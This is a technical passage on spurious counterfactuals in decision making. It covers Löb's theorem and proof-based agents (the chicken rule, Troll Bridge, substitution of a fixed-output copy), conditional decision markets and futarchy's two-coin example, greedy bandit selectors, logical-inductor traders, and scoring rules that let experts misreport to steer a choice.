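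### Removing Löb's theorem

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead of the agent. Most formal theories of knowledge and belief assume that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything the logic proves. Combined with self-referential sentences, these assumptions yield Löb's theorem, and the paper shows that several standard logics then become inconsistent. It proposes two logics that avoid this.

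Let Q be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". A $10 module that used such a logic could no longer derive Q from □Q → Q. It could still prove Q directly if it can run the selector's code and determine that the selector returns the $5, because Q is then vacuously true.

Giving up the theorem also has a drawback, because some programs rely on it to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. These programs cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will do the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls such a program FairBot and notes that, with a sound proof system, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Researchers have since checked proofs of such cooperation by computer. How long the programs have to search is still an open problem.

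### Giving the module a different agent

A module can avoid reasoning about the agent's actual choice by evaluating a modified copy of the agent that always picks the module's option. One proposal does this with an operator called CounterfactuallyDoing. In outline:

```
CounterfactuallyDoing(old_agent, situation, choice):
    define new_agent(self, s):
        if s = situation, return choice
        otherwise, return old_agent(new_agent, s)
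    return new_agent
```

The operator takes an agent, a situation and a choice. It returns a new agent that makes the given choice in that situation and otherwise runs the old agent's code. An agent in this system receives a pointer to itself as an input, and the operator redirects that pointer to the new agent.

The universe program also takes an agent as input. To evaluate taking the $10, the $10 module gives the universe a copy of the agent that always takes the $10, and proves that the universe returns 10. The $5 module does the same with a copy that always takes the $5. The original agent still searches for a proof that the $5 is worth more, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Its proofs are now about the two copies.

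This blocks the Löbian argument, which relied on the agent making the bad estimate true by refusing the $10. The estimate is now "The copy that takes the $10 gets 0," which is false whatever the original agent does.

Redirecting the pointer matters when an agent makes more than one decision. Suppose the agent first names a prize and then picks one, and gets the prize only if the two match. To evaluate naming the $10, the first module creates a copy that names the $10. When the copy reaches the second decision, it reasons about itself, so it picks the $10. If the pointer still led to the original agent, the copy might instead pick whatever the original would have named. The proposal's author expected the method to work with any reasonable proof search but had not tested it in a theorem prover.

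A reader objected that this is essentially causal decision theory, because fixing the agent's output is an intervention, so it might fail on the problems that led researchers to proof-based agents. The author replied that the aim was only to let an agent handle very simple decisions that involve proofs about itself, and that the operator could probably express other decision theories too.

How far the objection applies depends on how the designer writes the universe program. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the program calls the agent twice, once to fill the second box and once to make the choice. If the designer passes the modified copy to both calls, the module calculates that taking one box pays $1,000,000, a result that an ordinary causal intervention would not give. But if the predictor contains its own separately written copy of the agent, the operator leaves that copy unchanged.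 Soares and Fallenstein ask how an evaluator could recognize a copy written in another programming language, or represent an opponent that matches the agent's choice only 80% of the time. A designer who uses substitution must answer such questions before the module runs.

The author admits to a clearer failure in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if its own cooperation makes the other program cooperate. The module for cooperating tests a copy of the agent that always cooperates. Because that copy would cooperate whatever the opponent did, the opponent defects and the module returns 0. The module for defecting returns 1, so the agent defects and gets 1, although mutual cooperation would have given it 2. The author accepts the lower payoff, arguing that an agent should ignore the difference between reliably making a choice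 and committing to it in advance.

The failure depends on what the opponent must prove before it cooperates. FairBot only has to prove that the other program cooperates, which is easy when that program is a copy that always cooperates.

### When taking an action requires a broken proof

Fallenstein constructed a problem in which playing chicken leads the agent to the worse action. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 unless the agent's proof system proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. A sound system never proves this about an agent that takes action 1, so such an agent would get 10, but the provability-logic agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

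1. Suppose the system proves that action 1 pays 0, and suppose the agent nevertheless takes action 1.
2. The agent can easily prove that action 2 pays 5, and it searches from the best payoff down. It would therefore take action 1 only after proving that action 1 pays 10 or 5.
3. The system has now proved two different payoffs for action 1, so it also proves that the agent does not take action 1.
4. Under the rules of the problem, action 1 then pays 0.
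5. So if the system proves that action 1 pays 0, then action 1 does pay 0. By Löb's theorem, the system proves it, and the agent takes action 2.

The system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out situations in which its proofs contradict each other. Among the situations it cannot rule out, the agent takes action 1 only in these, and action 1 yields 0 in all of them. The module's estimate is correct for these situations, but the agent is not in any of them.

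Fallenstein's main concern was that nothing reveals the error. When a payoff depends directly on whether arithmetic is consistent, the agent finds no proof of what its actions pay, so a designer can see that something is missing. Here the system proves exactly one payoff for each action, but the payoff for action 1 is wrong. The lost money was less of a concern because researchers already knew of problems that defeat these agents. The optimality result also probably does not apply, since the payoff depends on what is provable about the agent as well as on what it does.

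Substitution avoids the wrong answer, provided the designer also applies the payoff rule to the copy. A copy that always takes action 1 gets 10 as long as the system has no proof that the copy does not take it. But the system cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The module therefore returns neither 0 nor 10 unless the designer adds consistency as an axiom.

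### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a related problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the first version, crossing has a utility of −10 if arithmetic is inconsistent and +10 otherwise, and staying put has a utility of 0. The agent takes the action with the highest provable utility.

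Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It must also have proved that crossing yields 0 or +10, so its proofs contradict each other and arithmetic is inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing yields −10, and it does not cross.

To Demski, the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode looks wrong, because the agent ought to be unsure. Demski doesn't object to the decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its logic is consistent and so has no proof that the bridge is safe. One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and hence that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. Demski compared this reasoning to that of a chess player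 who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, when the only evidence that the move is bad is that the player would reject it.

In a second version, which uses probabilities, the decision itself looks wrong. If the agent gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses at once. This is the chicken rule for probabilities, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of it. If the probability is above zero, the agent compares expected payoffs and stays put if they are equal.

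The same argument applies again. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, it will never choose to cross by comparing payoffs. It could cross only because of the chicken rule, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent becomes certain that crossing yields −10.

The agent would refuse to cross whatever the size of the loss from the explosion, even if it were only 0.000001. If the agent simply weighed a probability *q* of an explosion, crossing would be worth 10(1 − *q*) − 0.000001*q*, which is positive unless *q* is above about 99.99999%.

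Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help, because the troll can change its rule to match. If the agent explores at random, which is the probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule, the troll can treat exploration as another dumb reason to cross and punish it. Demski describes an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements through a market of simulated traders. This agent may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

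Demski calls the result a catch-22. The chicken rule protects the agent from ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common, but it also lets a troll set off another Löbian argument. Demski says Troll Bridge may be too hard, and treats it mainly as a test for theories of counterfactuals.

Substitution does better in the first version. A copy that always crosses gets +10 if arithmetic is consistent, so its module cannot prove that crossing gives −10. The module also cannot prove that crossing gives +10, but one that used probabilities could estimate a high value for crossing.

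*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* generalizes this escape. Suppose the agent's estimates don't have to follow its proofs, and it estimates the value of crossing at +10 and of staying put at 0. Even if it had proved that crossing was bad, it would still cross. It wouldn't be crossing for a dumb reason, so the troll wouldn't punish it, and the Löbian argument fails. An agent that followed logic more loosely might also escape, but then improving its reasoning could make its decisions worse.

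Letting estimates depart from proofs can make an agent exploitable. The same post argues that if its counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a series of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee a loss. In the bridge example the two match, because the agent never finds a proof that crossing is bad, but the post gives no general rule to ensure this.

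The table lists what each repair keeps from the module and where it is known to fail.

| Repair | Information withheld from the module | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken rule with an oracle | Any proof that the agent refuses the option | Fallenstein's problem; Troll Bridge |
| Chicken rule with a finite search | Proofs of refusal no longer than the first payoff proof | A wrong payoff with a short proof of another kind |
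| Search from the best payoff down | Proofs of refusal, unless the agent gets the best payoff anyway | Fallenstein's problem; Troll Bridge; agents that don't act on the search |
| Logic without Löb's theorem | The step from □Q → Q to Q | Direct proofs of the agent's choice; loss of FairBot's cooperation |
| Substitution of a fixed-output copy | The agent's actual choice in the situation | Defection against some programs that read its code; copies the designer missed |
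| Estimates that need not follow proofs | Nothing, but proofs no longer settle the estimate | Guaranteed losses on bets if estimates and conditional expectations differ; no general construction |

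## What a module infers from the supposition that its option is chosen

Many modules estimate an option's value without searching for proofs. They report an expected value, which is the average payoff over the cases in which the agent takes the module's option. A false "if" clause does not make such a module's answers true, and Löb's theorem does not directly apply to the module. But the module can still infer something about how the agent came to take the option from the supposition that the agent takes it.

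If the agent is certain to refuse the option, the module has no cases to average and returns 0/0, as in the choice between the two bills. Standard probability theory makes this certainty hard to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a probability distribution gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code also knows its own action. A programmer could make the module return a default value instead of an error, but a default of 0 for the $10 bill would bring back the original mistake.

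If the probability is small but positive, the module averages over a few unusual cases, and its answer depends on what made them unusual.

### Breakdowns and good reasons

In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the cosmic-ray example, the agent almost always takes the left of two paths, and damage could send it right. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that going left pays 5, going right pays 10, and going right with damaged circuits costs 100. Let *q* be the probability that the agent goes right while working properly, and *r* the probability that it goes right because of damage. The module for the right path reports

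(10*q* − 100*r*) / (*q* + *r*)

The module's estimate depends only on the ratio of *q* to *r*. If *r* is one in a million and *q* is one in a billion, the estimate is about −99.9. Shielding that made damage a thousand times rarer would not change the estimate if the agent also became a thousand times surer of going left.

The estimate exceeds the 5 for going left only if *q* is more than 21 times *r*. An agent that starts above this ratio goes right and gets 10. An agent that starts below it goes left, and each left turn gives it reason to lower *q* further, which pushes the estimate toward −100. Demski and Garrabrant think that an agent that always goes left because of this reasoning has gone wrong. Yet the average is accurate, since most of the agents on the right-hand path are damaged.

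The same inference can make an option look too good. In *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a professor considers slashing his own car's tires. He knows that he is sensible and would do this only for a good reason, such as needing an unimpeachable excuse to miss something he dreaded. So the cases in which he slashes his tires are mostly cases in which it makes sense. But if he did it now, without such a reason, he would just have flat tires. According to the post, this overestimate is hard to avoid for any agent that notices its own competence, however uncertain the agent is.

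A similar puzzle arises in ordinary conversation. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines telling someone on top of a tall building with no net below that they would die if they jumped. The person replies that they have no death wish, so if they jumped, there would be a net. Neither remark seems false. The standard explanation is that the first speaker holds the missing net fixed, while the second holds fixed the lack of a death wish. A selector needs estimates of the first kind.

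*Why would you do that?* shows what happens to a decision theory that uses the second kind. Professor Procrastinate declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If a module has to suppose that he accepts for reasons that make sense to him, it infers that he expects to finish, perhaps because he has a stronger sense of duty, and so accepting looks like a good idea.

The estimate is too low if the module's most likely explanation for the choice is a breakdown, and too high if it is a good reason. If the professor acts on his estimate, he soon finds out that he had no good reason, but the agent on the left path doesn't find out that its estimate is wrong.

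Conditioning can cause trouble even when the option isn't improbable. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that trades stocks and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The agent knows that a researcher can predict it perfectly and will learn whether the scandal is coming. It also knows that the researcher will then ask it for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

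Given that the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The agent pays because the first loss is smaller, although paying has no effect on the scandal. Averaged over all cases, an agent that pays loses about $100.2 million, and an agent that refuses loses about $0.6 million.

### A market for each option

People have built systems that evaluate options in this way, using a separate betting market for each option. The economist Robin Hanson proposed them in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets", and later used the name futarchy for a form of government in which voters would choose the goals and market prices would determine the policies. A company's board could also open one market on the stock price if it fires the CEO and another on the price if it keeps the CEO. Each market is a module, and a board that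 picks the option with the higher price is the selector.

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. A conditional market adds a rule: if the board does not take the option, the exchange voids the trades and returns everyone's money. Suppose a contract pays *X* and a trader buys it for *p*. If A is the event that the board takes the option, the trader's expected profit is

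P(A) × (E[*X* | A] − *p*)

This is positive whenever the price is below the conditional expectation, so trading pushes the price toward that expectation. In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson gets the same number without refunds. Traders can buy "$1 if there is a war and the US moves troops" and "$1 if the US moves troops", and the first price divided by the second is the probability of war given that the US moves troops.

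If P(A) is zero, a trader is certain of a refund, so the expected profit is zero at every price and the trader has no reason to prefer one price to another. The price is therefore undetermined, like 0/0.

Some economists think the conditional expectation is the right number to base a decision on. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) discusses whether the Democrats would do better with a candidate named Platner in or out of a race, and calls conditional probabilities "exactly what a decision maker needs".

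*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes a hypothetical case where they are not. A US election is coming, voters fear a nuclear attack by Kim Jong-un, and the world is in one of seven equally likely states. In each state, whether an attack happens does not depend on who wins the election.

| Kim's position | States | Clinton wins in | Bush wins in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | 4 | 2 (attack in 1) | 2 (attack in 1) |
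| Overthrown | 3 | 1 (no attack) | 2 (no attack) |

If someone intervened to make either candidate win, the chance of an attack would be 2/7. But Clinton wins in three of the possible states, one of which has an attack, so the probability of an attack given that she wins is 1/3. Given that Bush wins, it is 1/4. The probabilities differ because a Clinton victory is evidence that Kim is still in power, and a voter who compared the two prices would choose Bush.

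One reader asked when people find out whether Kim has fallen from power. If traders already know, the two prices are equal, because the chance of an attack under either candidate is 1/2 if he is in power and 0 if he is not. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when trading happens before an event that affects both the choice and the outcome, and the choice comes after that event.

### The two coins

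In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight reduced the problem to two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Each coin has its own market, where contracts pay $1 if that coin lands heads. When the markets close, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and voids the other market.

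Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this as a real market. In his version, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, everyone learns 24 hours before the market closes what kind of coin B is.

Consider a trader who buys a coin B contract for *p* before that announcement:

- With probability 59%, coin B turns out to be always heads. Its price rises to about $1, the organizer flips it, and the trader makes 1 − *p*.
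- With probability 41%, it turns out to be always tails. Its price falls to about zero, the organizer flips coin A instead, and the trader gets a refund.

The expected profit is 0.59 × (1 − *p*), which is positive at any price below $1. So traders should bid far more for coin B than for coin A, even though everyone agrees that coin A is more likely to land heads. Their bids for coin B reflect the circumstances in which someone would flip it. Like the professor's tires, coin B looks good because anyone who chose it would have a good reason to.

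Hanson's calculation allows for mistakes by supposing that the organizer flips the wrong coin with probability α, whichever kind coin B is. By Bayes' rule, the price of coin B before the announcement is then

0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α)

This is about 96 cents if α is 5% and 93 cents if α is 10%. It falls to 59 cents only when α reaches 50%, where the choice of coin gives no information about coin B.

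In Bailey's market, traders soon pushed coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. The formula gives that price if traders expect the wrong coin about 14% of the time. Another user created derivative markets on both coins to correct the gap, but it remained.

Dynomight had predicted this behavior and concluded that anyone who says futarchy works must state what extra assumptions rule the behavior out. Many Manifold users disagreed. The newsletter article accepts that the coin market doesn't produce meaningful probabilities, but compares this failure to gerrymandering, a real problem for republics though not a fundamental flaw. It lists three artificial features of the experiment: the odds were known exactly, the organizer revealed the truth about one option before the market closed, and the market's own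 prices determined which coin to flip.

The exact odds matter least, since they make the error easy to measure but do not cause it. Traders would overprice any option they expected to learn more about before the decision. The timing of the announcement is essential, but it also meant that everyone knew what coin B was by the close, when the prices were right. Bailey's test therefore showed a large bias in the early prices, but not a bad decision.

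Dynomight acknowledged this and proposed a version in which the bias can last until the close. Every day, someone draws a random number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the markets close immediately. On a 2, everyone learns what kind of coin B is. On any other number, nothing happens. The close and the announcement are equally likely to come first, so if coin B has the higher price, a coin B contract has four possible results:

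| First event | Kind of coin B | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Always heads | 29.5% | Pays $1 |
| Announcement | Always tails | 20.5% | Refund |
| Close | Always heads | 29.5% | Pays $1 |
| Close | Always tails | 20.5% | Pays nothing |

Ignoring the refund, the contract pays in 59 of every 79.5 cases, so its price is about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for coin A. If the market closes first, the organizer flips coin B, the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But by the same arithmetic, coin B has the higher price whenever its chance of being always heads is above about 43%, so the loss could be as much as 17 points.

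Another test on Manifold went better for futarchy. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the site, locking in each move before opening that round's markets. Each of the three moves had a market on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move. Manifold played the move with the highest price, and won 4–3. The conditions favored accurate prices, because the price alone determined the choice and no announcement was due before the markets closed. But a player choosing at random would win such a match about half the time, and the newsletter article doesn't treat the result as a meaningful test.

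### Why Hanson calls the flaw minor

Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both coin cases and that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He calls this decision selection bias and says he has discussed it since 1999. It occurs only when traders set the price, then new information appears, and then someone uses that information to make the decision. He thinks practical systems can usually avoid this sequence.

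*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, illustrates the sequence with a board's decision whether to fire a CEO. The company's stock value if the board fires the CEO and its value if the board keeps the CEO form a point on a graph. Traders know only that the point lies somewhere in an oval, but the board will learn exactly where before it decides. Traders therefore estimate the value of firing by averaging only over the points where the board would fire the CEO, and the value of keeping by averaging only over the points where it would keep the CEO. In Hanson's example, firing gives the higher stock value at the center of the oval, but keeping has the higher average. He chose the oval to produce the worst case, and found such reversals rare when he varied the correlation between the two values.

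Most of his remedies change who trades and when. People who know what the decision-maker knows should be free to trade, so that the price reflects their information before the decision. The decision-maker should announce the decision just before making it, so that traders don't have to worry that it will come later and rest on facts they haven't seen. It also helps to measure prices over a short, known period and to pay more for information just before that period begins.

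For the version with a random close, Hanson would open new markets before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. Coin B would then trade at 59 cents, because its contract would cover only a flip today. If the organizer could wait for the announcement, the "wait" contract would be worth about 84 cents (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60), since the organizer would flip coin B if it were always heads and coin A otherwise. The original coin B price had combined the value of flipping the coin now with the value of being able to choose it later.

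His other remedy is to make some decisions at random. A decision-maker could promise to roll two dice and, if both show a one, let a coin toss decide. Prices conditional on that roll would be unbiased, because the result of a coin toss is unrelated to the merits of the options. To reduce the losses from random decisions, Hanson suggests rejecting about 5% of the changes that the system would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates for rejecting a change, but the estimates for adopting one could still be biased. A commenter asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. Otherwise, the contracts for rejection would cover both random and deliberate rejections, and the deliberate ones would still carry information.

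*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a post from January 2026, rejects the whole approach. It argues that randomizing recovers causal estimates only by breaking the link between prices and decisions, and that no payout rule can both reward traders for causal knowledge and let anyone act on it. Forecasters' incentives are a separate difficulty when they know that their reports affect the choice.

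### When only the price decides

Several participants on both sides accept that conditional estimates can be the right ones if the price alone determines the choice. Anders_H proposed an absolute commitment to choose the president by the market alone, and thought it would work in theory. A commenter on Overcoming Bias had written a post arguing that conditional markets are evidential and not causal, but found it plausible that the prices would be causal if Disney decided whether to sue Apple based only on the market and everyone knew it.

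In the coin example, suppose no announcement is coming and nobody will learn anything more about coin B. A trader who bids coin B up from 59 cents to 61 cents makes the organizer flip it, and has paid 61 cents for a 59% chance of a dollar. The trader gets no refund if coin B is always tails. Traders with the same information therefore have no reason to bid coin B above the other coin, so the organizer flips the better coin.

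The sides disagree about whether real decisions meet this condition, that the price the decision-maker reads already reflects everything that will influence the choice. Hanson thinks good rules can bring a market close enough to it. Dynomight doubts this because traders know different things. An early trader doesn't know the final price, and learning that an option won is evidence that other traders had good news about it. Letting the market make the decision does not by itself remove that evidence, as the version with a random close shows.

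Something outside the market can also override it. One commenter imagined a corporate raider who takes over Tesla, fires Elon Musk and damages the company. The price conditional on Musk's firing would then be low even if he were a bad CEO. Hanson answered that the board should instead run a market on whether to approve the firing, a decision the board controls. The commenter replied that the raider might replace the board too. The raider plays the same role as the cosmic ray, which makes the agent go right regardless of its estimates. The professor's unexplained good reason is like the announcement about coin B, since in both cases the choice would depend on information that the estimate doesn't include.

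Hanson argued that traders and decision-makers should use the same conditional, whichever is most profitable. The commenter who gave the Disney example replied that even a trader who believes in causal decision theory has to bet on P(*X* | A), because the contract pays according to what happens when A occurs. Profits in such a market therefore can't show which conditional a decision-maker should use.

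Newcomb-like problems also remain difficult. Suppose the stock-trading agent let two markets decide whether to pay the researcher, and the researcher could predict their prices. Although the prices alone would determine the choice, they would still imply a loss of $100 million for paying and $150 million for refusing. A causal decision theorist would consider these numbers wrong, but an evidential decision theorist would not.

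Hanson's remedy gives the modules more information, whereas most repairs for proof-based modules withhold information of a different sort. Traders need the facts that will influence the choice, such as what kind of coin B is, while the $10 module went wrong by using the choice itself. But traders who know all those facts and the decision rule can often work out the choice too. The probability of the losing option then falls to zero, and its contracts are certain to be refunded.

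Suppose coin B lands heads 70% of the time but trades at 30 cents, and everyone expects the organizer to flip coin A. A trader who knows the true odds gains nothing by buying a few contracts on coin B, because the exchange will return the money when the organizer flips coin A. Only someone rich enough to push the price of coin B above 60 cents can make the organizer flip it and profit.

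## Training and paying modules when only the chosen option is observed

Suppose option X gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and option Y always gives 0.5. X is better on average, but the selector can learn this only by taking X. It keeps taking X as long as the average of X's observed rewards is at least 0.5. If the average falls below 0.5, the selector switches to Y and never switches back, because Y's rewards carry no information that could change its estimate for X.

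This selector abandons the better option with probability 2/3. To see why, keep a running count that goes up by 1 when X pays and down by 1 when it doesn't. The average is at least 0.5 exactly when the count is at least 0, so the selector gives up the first time the count reaches −1. Let *h* be the probability that the count ever falls one step below its current level. With probability 0.4 the next payoff is 0, and the count has fallen that step. Otherwise the count rises, and it must later fall two steps, which has probability *h* × *h*. So

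*h* = 0.4 + 0.6*h*²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The count rises by 0.2 per round on average, so it has some chance of never falling below its starting level, which rules out 1.

In 40% of runs, the first payoff is 0 and the selector leaves X immediately. In longer runs, the final estimate can be quite close to the truth. For example, a selector that leaves after 101 rounds has received a payoff of 1 from X 50 times, an average of 0.495. Another hundred rounds would probably lift the average back above 0.5, but the selector has stopped choosing X. The error starts as ordinary sampling noise and becomes spurious when the selector acts on it.

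Statisticians call this kind of problem a bandit problem, after slot machines. A selector is greedy if it always takes the option that currently looks best. In a standard example, a greedy selector tries each option once. If the best option returns 0 and another returns 1, the selector never takes the best option again, because the other option's average stays above 0. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves bounds on the chance of such failures when a different person makes each choice and can see all the earlier results.

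*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives a condition, called self-identifiability, under which greedy selectors succeed in the long run. Roughly, the true average payoff of any worse option, together with the selector's prior information about the payoffs, must be enough to show that the option is worse. For example, a selector with prior information that one of its two options averaged 0.6 could use Y's payoffs to identify Y as the worse option. Without this condition, a greedy selector has some chance of getting stuck on a decoy forever.

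A designer can make this less likely by starting X with imaginary successes. With ten of them, the count starts at 10 and has to fall 11 steps, which has probability (2/3)¹¹, or about 1.2%. The successes have to outnumber any imaginary failures, because five of each would leave the starting count at 0.

Optimism lowers the total reward when X really is worse. If X returned 1 only 40% of the time, the original selector would leave after 5 rounds on average and earn 0.5 less in total than if it always took Y. With ten imaginary successes, it would stay for 55 rounds on average and earn 5.5 less. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) analyzes this trade-off for selectors that face a fixed number of rounds. In its setting, the expected loss from getting stuck falls exponentially as the imaginary evidence grows, but the loss from trying bad options for longer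 rises. The paper argues that a designer with a limited number of rounds should accept some risk of getting stuck. In simulations, its tuned greedy selectors matched or beat leading bandit algorithms.

### A trader that never loses money

The selector in this example was unlucky, but Garrabrant showed that a module can keep a wrong estimate indefinitely even without bad luck, because "untaken actions are not observable". His example uses a logical inductor, which relies on a market of simulated traders.

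An agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Its utility is a tenth of the amount it takes, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. Each time, the agent uses the market to estimate the expected utility of taking each bill, and it takes the $5 if that estimate is higher. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and spends it on conditional contracts that hold the estimate at about 0.5 for the $5 and about 0 for the $10.

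The agent takes the $5 and gets 0.5. The trader's bets on the $5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them. Its bets on the $10 are void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader therefore has as much money as before and can do the same in the next round. The other traders are too poor to move either estimate much, so the agent keeps taking the $5.

The price of the $10 is badly wrong, but this is compatible with the definition of a logical inductor. The definition requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and nobody can profit from correcting this price while the contracts never pay out.

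Garrabrant proved that some logical inductors behave like this, but his proof doesn't show that a typical one would. One reader asked whether a single dominant trader represented the real difficulty. Another researcher replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often study the worst case and expect the problems they find to have counterparts in real systems.

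The same reader suggested giving money before each decision to traders who would bet that every action had at least a small probability. The dominant trader would then have to bet against them. This doesn't work, because the trader's contracts on the $10 stay void until the agent actually takes the $10, even if the market assigns some probability to that action.

The two bills stand in for harder problems, where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience. Another commenter pointed out that the example itself is easy to solve, since the agent can prove what each bill pays and the designer could force the market's prices to agree with proofs.

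### One belief state for each action

In Garrabrant's example, one market covers both bills. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a scheme that is closer to having separate modules. (A Garrabrant inductor is a logical inductor.) The agent builds a separate belief state for each action:

1. For each action it could take, the agent gives every trader that action as an input and collects the trader's bets. The resulting prices form the belief state for that action, which assigns a probability to each way the logical facts could turn out.
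2. The agent calculates its expected utility under each belief state and takes the action with the highest.
3. In later rounds, the agent works out which actions it took before. It sets each trader's budget according to the bets the trader made when given those actions.

The error arises at the third step because a trader's bets about an action affect its budget only if the agent takes that action. A trader that is accurate about the actions the agent takes can therefore make any bets about the others without losing money.

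As a simplified example, suppose two traders both value the $5 correctly at 0.5, but the first values the $10 at 1 and the second at 0. The market averages their opinions in proportion to their wealth. If the first trader has 40% of the wealth, the estimate for the $10 is 0.4 and the agent takes the $5. Both traders were right about the $5, so their wealth doesn't change, and the estimate for the $10 is 0.4 again in the next round. If the first trader had started with 60%, the agent would have taken the $10 and the second trader would have lost money. Whether the agent ever learns the value of the $10 therefore depends on how the wealth is initially divided.

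The belief states for the actions the agent takes become accurate, because together they form a logical inductor. An engineer who compared the agent's past predictions with what happened would find them accurate, since the record contains only actions the agent took. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline and says it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

Neither trader in the example has any information about how the agent chooses, so hiding the selector's code from the modules would make no difference here, although it helped when the modules were proof searches.

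### Lowering a rival's price for free

The second trader in the example has a wrong opinion, but a module that optimizes for a high score may have an incentive to report a wrong estimate even when it has the right one.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The manager opens a conditional market on each developer. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%.

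If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B. The market on A is then void, so the expert earns nothing for correcting its price, and there is nothing to earn on B because its price was already right. The expert can instead correct A to 70% and push B below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert collects the reward for the correction. Pushing B down costs the expert nothing, because the market on B is now void. The manager has hired the worse developer and will never see how B would have done, which makes the false price for B a spurious counterfactual.

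The size of the incentive depends on how the market pays. Most designs use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Under one common formula, the quadratic score, an expert who moves a price from *p* to *r* and believes that the true probability is *q* expects to earn

2(*p* − *q*)² − 2(*r* − *q*)²

Moving A's price from 60% to 70% therefore earns the expert 0.02, but only if the manager hires A. The rule gives good incentives within each market but not across the two, because the expert's reports also determine which market pays, and the expert earns most from the market whose price it has corrected the most.

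The correction can even be bad news about the option the expert promotes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a market that gives solar energy a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind energy a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert still reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for showing that solar is a poor investment.

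An expert who works alone may also favor options whose results are easy to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action leads to a good outcome half the time and another does so a quarter of the time. The decision-maker pays the expert the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expert's expected score is about −0.69. If the expert claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.56.

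None of these experts has a stake in which option wins, apart from their payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies experts who do, such as a weather forecaster whose relative owns the hall that the mayor will rent if the forecast is for rain. Their payment has to offset that stake, whereas modules without one need a payment that doesn't depend on which option they get the selector to take.

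### Dividing the score by the probability of the choice

Chen and colleagues construct such a payment, called a decision scoring rule. The decision-maker gives every option a positive probability, draws one at random, and divides the score for that option by the probability it had. If option *a* has probability *d(a)* and would earn a module an expected score of *s(a)*, the module's expected payment is the sum over all options of

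*d(a)* × *s(a)* / *d(a)* = *s(a)*

The rule divides the score for the chosen option's forecast by the probability of choosing that option. If that probability is 0.01, the rule multiplies the score by 100 to make up for how rarely the option is chosen. The probabilities cancel in the module's expected payment, which is the same as if the decision-maker took every option and scored every forecast. The module therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice.

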